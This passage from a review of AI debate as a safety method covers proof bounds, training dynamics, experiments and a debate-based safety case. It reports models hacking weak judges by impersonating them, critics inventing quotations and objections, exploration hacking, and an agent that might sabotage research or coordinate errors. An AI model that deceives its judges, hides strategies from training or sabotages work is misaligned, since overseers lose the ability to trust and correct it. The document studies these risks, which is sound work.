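The lower bound comes from counting the positions a verifier could read. A verifier that reads 20 bits, choosing each after seeing the last, can reach at most about a million positions across all possible runs. If it could never reach some input bit that affects the correct verdict, it would sometimes give the wrong one.

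Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that the functions a verifier can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a polynomially long hint that depends only on the length of the input. By the debate theorem, such problems already have a polynomial-time judge. The proposer writes out that judge's entire calculation and the critic points to an error in it, so the verifier doesn't have to repeat the calculation. If the calculation took 10¹⁸ gates, the verifier would read only 63 bits.

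The upper and lower bounds may be close for problems whose answers are easy to check. A proof that a function in NP needs at least log₂ n + 6 bits would imply that any circuit for it has at least 8n gates. The best lower bound of this kind that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite is about 5n gates.

### What the bit count leaves out

Brown-Cohen and colleagues see their result as strong theoretical support for debate because human time is expensive. But the number of bits doesn't measure how skilled the judge must be or how much work the debaters do.

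In the example, anyone can see whether two bits differ. In a debate about medical research, the disputed entry might be the claim that a trial has no serious flaws. The judge would read only one bit to see that entry, but a specialist could need a week to decide whether it is true. The last step of the proof also requires both debaters to know how the judge works, because the proposer writes out the judge's calculation. Nobody can write out a person's judgement gate by gate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list human judgement and opaque judges, such as language models, among their open problems.

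The debaters have unlimited computing power in this model, and the proposer may have to write down a million values so that the verifier can read 23 bits. The result therefore does not conflict with Li and colleagues' bound of roughly ρᵈ questions, which also counts the questions the critic must answer itself.

### Rewinding the prover

Guan and colleagues' rewinding method also reduces the number of human judgements, but without using an opponent. The prover first works through the computation and fixes a complete record of it, including the answers it expects people to give. Before each question, the verifier restores the prover to its state when it fixed the record, so its answers are as fixed as if it had published the entire record.

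A standard proof technique confirms that the result follows from the recorded answers, and the verifier checks a random sample of those answers with people. If the computation is robust, so that a false result requires more than a fraction ε of the answers to be wrong, the chance that t checks miss every wrong answer is at most

(1 − ε)ᵗ.

For ε = 0.3, nine checks reduce this to 4%, and 80 reduce it to less than one in a trillion. The formula does not depend on the length of the computation, which is why the number of queries in the handwritten-digit test barely changed with the size of the computation.

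Rewinding also replaces the cryptography that other systems use to stop a prover from changing its record. In a separate test on an ordinary computation without human judgements, this made the prover about twice as fast. But in the digit test, the prover took about 60 times as long as evaluating the largest computations directly. That ratio would be lower if each query took much longer than a table lookup.

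The guarantee holds only if the verifier restores everything the prover could use as memory, including its source of random numbers. Guan and colleagues also do not count the resources needed to save and restore a model. They acknowledge that their digit test did not need a prover, since it only required the majority answer across many views of an image, which the verifier could have estimated by sampling views itself. The method becomes useful when the computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions.

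### How deep a debate should go

A short debate about a research report may leave the judge to decide whether the whole statistical analysis is sound. A longer one might narrow the dispute to a single cell in a spreadsheet, but it takes more time and gives a liar more chances to confuse the judge.

Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements with a judge who can keep only three in mind at once. In theory that is enough to judge the debate, just as a novice can judge a game of Go. But they expect that people who judge this way may be weaker or more prone to error. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by William Saunders and others in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Zhang and colleagues also point out that when the total effort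 is fixed, adding checks leaves less effort for each one.

Suppose a judge who considers the whole dispute at once is wrong 35% of the time. Suppose also that each split halves this error by making the final question easier, but adds a small risk of confusion that leads to the wrong verdict.

| Splits | Correct verdicts, 3% risk per split | Correct verdicts, 1% risk per split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 65% |
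| 1 | 80% | 82% |
| 3 | 87% | 93% |
| 5 | 85% | 94% |
| 10 | 74% | 90% |

The best depth is three splits in one case and five in the other. If a split does not make the final question easier, it only adds risk. The risk per split is likely to rise as debaters learn what confuses the judge, so the best depth for today's debaters may be too deep for better-trained ones.

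## Whether training finds the honest strategy

A proof that honesty is the best strategy doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. Gradient descent, the method that trains these models, takes small steps, each making recently successful behaviour a little more likely. In a game, every step also changes what the opponent should do.

### How training can miss the equilibrium

Consider again a critic with time to check only one chapter of a report, and suppose the report has two chapters. The proposer hides an error in chapter 1 with probability x and otherwise in chapter 2. The critic checks chapter 1 with probability y. It catches the error with probability

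xy + (1 − x)(1 − y).

In the only equilibrium, both probabilities are 50%. Suppose both sides adjust their probabilities by gradient descent with a step size of 0.05, and the proposer starts at 60%.

| Updates | Proposer hides the error in chapter 1 | Critic checks chapter 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 50% |
| 16 | 50% | 61% |
| 32 | 38% | 49% |
| 47 | 50% | 37% |
| 63 | 64% | 50% |

The two sides' strategies circle the equilibrium, and each cycle takes them about 37% further from it. Smaller steps slow this drift but do not reverse it.

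*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) cites classic results on no-regret learning rules, under which a player's average result approaches that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. If both players use such rules, their play averaged over time converges to an equilibrium. But developers normally deploy the last version of a model, which may be anywhere on the circle. When a game has several equilibria, play can also jump between them. *DICE* (2026), a paper on coordinating groups of language models, reports repeated jumps of this kind when training has no term that favours more random play.

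A critic can also lose its ability to refute a lie. Suppose the critic always looks up citations, so the proposer learns to invent them in only one in 10,000 debates. If each training step uses 500 debates, the critic meets an invented citation only about once every 20 steps. Training on everything else may make it less likely to check, and then inventing citations would win debates again. Developers can keep training the critic to check by having it also debate earlier versions of the proposer, which takes extra computing power.

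Training also stops short of an exact equilibrium. In the earlier game with opposed rewards, a debater facing an honest opponent earned 0.5 for telling the truth and 0.1 for lying. Lying on 2% of questions therefore lowers its average reward by only 0.008. If training ends when neither side could gain more than 0.01 by changing its strategy, the debater may still be lying on those questions.

### Learning how the judge decides

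Most theorems about debate assume that the debaters already know how the judge will respond to every argument. Lechner and colleagues drop this assumption. In their model, questions arrive one at a time, the proposer answers, the two sides argue, and a verifier gives a verdict. The debaters know which verifiers are possible but not which one they face. They never see the true answers, and they do better the fewer wrong answers the proposer gives.

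The usual objective for each debater is to lose as few debates as possible, which works badly for a critic that is still learning. In the worst case, the proposer always gives a correct answer with an irrefutable argument, and the critic loses every debate whatever it does. Judged by this worst case, every critic is equally good, including one that always agrees with the proposer.

Lechner and colleagues illustrate the danger with a single repeated yes-or-no question. The proposer has two arguments available. One is decisive, so the verifier gives the true answer whatever the critic says. With the other, the verifier repeats the critic's answer. The proposer does not know which argument is which. It picks an answer and an argument at random, keeps them while it wins, and tries another combination when it loses.

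| Proposer's choice | If the critic always agrees | If the critic always disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, decisive argument | Wins | Wins |
| Right answer, other argument | Wins | Loses and tries again |
| Wrong answer, decisive argument | Loses and tries again | Loses and tries again |
| Wrong answer, other argument | Wins and repeats the mistake forever | Loses and tries again |

The proposer has at least a one in four chance of being wrong each time the question comes up with the agreeable critic, but makes at most 1.5 mistakes in total, on average, with the critic that disagrees, however often the question comes up.

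Lechner and colleagues therefore judge the critic by its regret, which leaves out the debates it could not have won. In T debates, let U be the number in which the proposer gives a correct answer with an irrefutable argument. The proposer makes no mistake in those debates, so it makes at most T − U mistakes. Exactly one side loses each debate, so T is the sum of both sides' losses, and

mistakes ≤ proposer's losses + (critic's losses − U).

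The term in brackets is the critic's regret. If both sides keep their regret low, the proposer seldom answers wrongly.

Even this objective does not guarantee learning. In another example, the debaters know the answer to every question except one. On the questions they know, the proposer can defend the correct answer only by guessing which of two arguments will work, so it may lose half of its debates against a good critic. A proposer that keeps guessing at random on the unknown question also loses half of its debates. It is therefore optimal by the standard of worst-case regret, although it may be wrong half of the time. Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, because the first verdict on the unknown question reveals its answer.

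Lechner and colleagues conclude that cooperation deserves more attention as a training method. But an opposed proposer that remembered the first verdict would also make at most one mistake and would meet the same worst-case standard. The example is better evidence against that standard than against opposition. Cooperating debaters in the model also both want to find the truth, which developers of untrusted models cannot assume.

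The results on judges' errors are more worrying. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels, k wrong labels add roughly k mistakes. In debate, for any number d, there are problems on which a learner makes at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, but on the order of d × k mistakes if the judge gives k wrong verdicts. With d = 10, a hundred wrong verdicts could cause around a thousand wrong answers. These results assume the worst possible choice of both questions and errors. A judge's errors may come closer to that worst case when trained debaters seek them out than when they occur at random.

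### Early training and a cheaper substitute

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters to debate stories that the judge could not read. They fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo on human verdicts to serve as the judge. Training the model to win debates raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, whereas training a consultant to persuade the judge did not improve accuracy. The trained debaters also quoted almost twice as many words from the story as they had before training.

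The results gave little evidence that refutation caused the gain. Judges were right 77% of the time after debates and 75% after reading arguments by two consultants who never saw each other's. One-turn debates, which left no room for a reply, worked as well as two-turn debates. The researchers assigned the sides, so they could not test whether training made a model's own answers more accurate.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied that question in 2026 without training a model at all. For each problem, Gould and colleagues there had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. That took about 52,500 calls to the model and cost around $500 per problem. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, then estimated the probability that each solution was correct after reading the arguments. If J(a, c) is its estimate for solution a after critique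 c, ideal play selects the solution

a* = arg max (over a) min (over c) J(a, c).

This is the solution that does best against its most damaging critique. Rebuttals add a third level, as in the debate about the drug trial.

To imitate partly trained players, the researchers used best-of-n selection, which draws n options at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one with the best score. If N options are ranked from worst to best, the option with rank k is selected with probability

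(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions, best-of-10 selects the highest-scoring one 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a random pick. The researchers applied this selection backwards from the end of the tree and could strengthen each player separately. They used 28 problems on which Sonnet usually failed, drawn from competitive programming, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and miniF2F, a set of theorems to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proofs.

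Without a critic, harder selection on the programming problems led to judge hacking, in which the judge's approval rose while the share of correct solutions fell. Adding a critic reduced approval and raised accuracy on both programming and Lean. Adding a rebuttal improved results further on programming and puzzles but worsened them on Lean. Replacing the debate with an equal length of extra thinking by the proposer helped less than debate on programming and puzzles but more on Lean.

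Selecting stronger critics made no measurable difference to the overall results. A single prompted critique was about as useful as the most damaging of ten. In a follow-up analysis, extra critiques helped mostly when the researchers averaged the judge's scores over them. The null result is weak evidence, because the experiment used few problems and harder selection from a fixed pool also makes the estimates noisier.

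Stronger critics helped on five of the ten programming problems because they found inputs on which a program failed. One problem concerned a random walk that starts at the centre of a small network and stops when it has visited every point. For a centre with two neighbours, the proposer's formula gave an average of 6 steps. A weak critic also arrived at 6, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critic said the correct number was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The correct number is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first neighbour and an average of four more to reach the second. The judge was right to reject the program, but it relied on a counterexample with incorrect arithmetic.

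### Training against a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues carried out the full training procedure in August 2026. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they froze. The tasks were competition-style mathematics problems, and the judge could solve about two thirds of them by itself. The policy started slightly below the judge's level and soon overtook it.

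The same network wrote solutions as proposer and short attacks on them as critic. The judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in favour and the critic's was the remainder, so six favourable votes gave them 0.75 and 0.25. To train a turn, the researchers kept the earlier turns fixed, sampled several versions of that turn and ran the rest of the debate from each one.

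| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, reading only the solution | 72.6% |
| The judge, after a debate | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between the single-player baseline and training on true answers. The comparison uses three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run trained on true answers. The reported 99.87% probability that debate was better than the baseline is too high, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

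After the peak, the baseline policy's accuracy fell while the judge's approval kept rising. Debate kept accuracy near its peak. This difference matters more than debate's two extra points because, on a task without known answers, developers could not tell when to stop training the baseline.

The researchers scored the judge's verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when they are perfect and 0 when they are unrelated to the truth. The coefficient fell steadily in the baseline and stayed stable for much longer under debate. By 30% of the way through baseline training, about 90% of solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or another participant. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Under debate the proposer did not develop these tricks, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed.

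Kenton and colleagues also looked for cycling by making each version of a player debate slightly earlier and later opponents. If the players were cycling through the same strategies, each would keep gaining against slightly earlier opponents. The proposer improved until about 40% of the way through training and the critic until about 25%, after which there was no clear pattern. This is good evidence against steady cycling in that run. The researchers had cut the learning rate to a quarter for stability. They did not compare versions from far apart in training, so a late critic may have forgotten how to refute early mistakes without the test showing it.

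#### Weaker judges and misleading instructions

In a second set of runs, the researchers prevented the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. The baseline now hacked the judge faster. One critique helped, and a critique followed by a rebuttal helped more, raising accuracy almost to the level the normal judge had reached with a critique alone. A rebuttal had made no difference with the normal judge.

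The debaters behaved worse than these scores suggest. The critic mostly bluffed when facing the weakened judge. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely said that the proposer had misread the problem, and used bold type and capitals for emphasis. The proposer used similar tactics when it could give a rebuttal. The judge still made better decisions with the rebuttal, perhaps because the exchange drew its attention to mathematical details.

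The researchers then told the proposer to give wrong answers. Accuracy started very low, but training brought it back to about the usual peak because wrong answers lost debates. When they told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, it kept inventing errors despite training, and the judge's verdicts got worse, although the proposer's accuracy still recovered. An instruction that lowers reward is a mild test, because training gives the model no incentive to drop a hidden aim that doesn't lower reward, such as the secret disclosures that Holland and colleagues describe.

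#### Restraining the critic

All of these debates limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew longer and the critic soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. The limit prevents this but may leave an honest critic without room to explain a subtle error. Even with the limit, the critic learned to quibble over the wording of problems. Under one version of its instructions, the critic was supposed to confirm correct solutions, but by the end of training it rarely did, because it earned more reward by attacking them.

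Separate training runs that used the true answers showed that the critic was better at recognising whether a solution was right than at convincing the judge. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict.

Developers could instead limit how hard the debaters optimise. A quantiliser picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of its options, such as the top tenth, rather than always taking the best, so it is less likely to find the rare move that exploits a judge's error. When researchers applied this idea to a version of the handwritten-digit game in 2026, stronger optimisation made a lone adviser's answers less accurate but had little effect on debate. But debate was barely better than averaging the judge's guesses over random pixels, and it had no clear advantage over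 consultancy once the judge had trained on the same kind of game. In that setting, the opponent seems mainly to have stopped the first player from exploiting the judge's errors.

### Why the experiments disagree

Kenton and colleagues compare their work with concurrent experiments by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, so the judge's verdicts got worse.

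These two results are compatible because training responds to differences in reward. Suppose a judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones. After the critic learns to attack everything, the judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. If half of the solutions are correct, the judge's accuracy drops from 75% to 57.5%, but a correct solution still earns more than a wrong one on average. Arcadia Alignment also argues that a judge only needs to be informative on average for the proposer to improve. However, the difference in acceptance rates shrinks from 50 percentage points to 15, and if it disappears, the proposer can no longer learn from the reward to prefer correct solutions.

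Kenton and colleagues attribute the contrast partly to saturation. Wells and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B, which could already solve most of the problems and recognise errors in solutions. This is probably why they weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Saturation plausibly encourages false attacks. If 95 of 100 solutions are correct, a critic that objects only to real errors can win at most five debates, compared with 25 if 75 are correct. But saturation cannot be the whole explanation, because the critic also came to dominate in Kenton and colleagues' unsaturated runs when it had no word limit.

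The critics in both experiments had a reason to attack correct solutions, because a payoff of 1 − r rewards a critic for every rejection, justified or not. This payoff relies on the judge to recognise false objections. Limiting the critic's words makes the incentive harder to act on but doesn't remove it. Nobody has yet tested the same models, judge and rewards on both easy and hard problems, which would separate the two explanations.

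The value of training the critic is also in dispute. Arcadia Alignment found no benefit from stronger critics, whereas in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, debate with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline. Full training can learn a trick that works on every problem, which best-of-n selection cannot do because it chooses among answers to one problem at a time. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the data, the ability to persuade the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did. A proposer may therefore learn to beat a fixed critic the same way it learns to beat a fixed judge.

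Guan and Hou had the least success. They trained the prover and estimator of prover-estimator debate from a one-billion-parameter Llama model, using questions about long stories. The estimator's probabilities did not become reliably more accurate and often stayed near 50%. The prover's smaller claims drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support. Runs with three- and eight-billion-parameter models also failed.

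Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between what the protocol rewards and what gradient descent can learn. Their measurements fit a simpler explanation, that the prover was hardly trained. They updated it once every five iterations for at most 100 iterations, or 20 updates in the main run, and its behaviour stayed almost identical to the original model's. They also trained the estimator to match a stronger model's verdicts on individual claims, instead of giving it the payoffs the theorem assumes.

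Model size alone is a poor explanation, because Arnesen and colleagues' debaters also had eight billion parameters and used stories from the same collection, and they learned to win. Those debaters had first imitated transcripts of good debates, and their task did not require them to split claims or estimate probabilities. Guan and Hou list small models and shallow debates among their limitations, and propose training the estimator separately before the two sides compete. Their result shows that training for prover-estimator debate is hard to get started, but it gives little evidence about what the models would learn if training succeeded.

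### From winning debates to safe deployment

Even if training works, a developer needs further arguments before relying on the model. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, sets out the arguments needed. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an isolated data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, after which the developers reset the data centre.

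The case rests on four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the whole game, not just a point where small changes bring no gain.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low during deployment.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The second claim depends on the judge, on avoiding obfuscated arguments and on stable decompositions. The other three concern training and deployment.

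#### Exploration

A plateau in reward is only weak evidence for the first claim, because the model may never have tried a better strategy. Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids a strategy so that training cannot reinforce it. For instance, a critic might never use a strong counterargument, in order to keep it from people.

One proposed test is to keep training the critic while the proposer stays fixed. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, this suggests the critic was not missing a much stronger attack. But the result would be the same if the critic were avoiding such attacks. Other ideas include estimating what a trusted model could achieve with many attempts, and looking inside the network for signs of unexplored strategies. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to obtain a robust guarantee and call this a major gap.

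#### Generalisation

A model that was honest in training may behave differently in use, either because the work is unfamiliar or because it was only pretending to be honest. Buhl and colleagues therefore want debate and training to continue during deployment. Debaters would argue over every action the model takes, and developers would retrain it at short intervals on the verdicts. The model's final paper would have to pass several debates with a specially trained checker.

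The agent would then face the same incentives in use as in training. This does not help with errors the judge always misses. A paper could also mislead through a series of true statements that each look harmless.

#### Tolerance of rare errors

Let ρ be the most harm that any single decision can do, k the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, and ε′ the error rate after training. Buhl and colleagues suggest that over T decisions the total harm could be limited to the order of

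ρk√T + ρε′T.

More frequent retraining reduces the first term but not the second, which grows with every decision. The bound is useful only if no single decision can do much damage, so that ρ is small.

In the research example, the developer would have to show that effective sabotage takes more bad actions than the agent could get away with in one run. If a run has 10,000 actions and the error rate is 0.1%, the agent makes an average of ten errors per run. That may be tolerable if sabotage takes 50 coordinated errors, but the average would be the same if the agent made no errors in 99 runs and 1,000 in the next. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as possible, and they rely on resets and frequent retraining to stop errors from accumulating. They note that the model might still coordinate its errors across separate runs without any communication between them, since it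 makes the decisions in each.

The argument fails if one mistake could be catastrophic, because retraining would come too late and a low average error rate gives little assurance that the mistake won't happen. Buhl and colleagues suggest holding debates about possible actions before the agent acts, but they are far from confident that this would be enough. They do not think current techniques could support a strong safety case even when no single mistake would be catastrophic.

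The evidence would also need regular review, because continued training may make the agent more capable. Sabotage that once took 50 bad actions might then take only five. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises research on alignment safety cases for paying too little attention to this maintenance, which established safety-critical industries treat as part of a safety case throughout a system's life.
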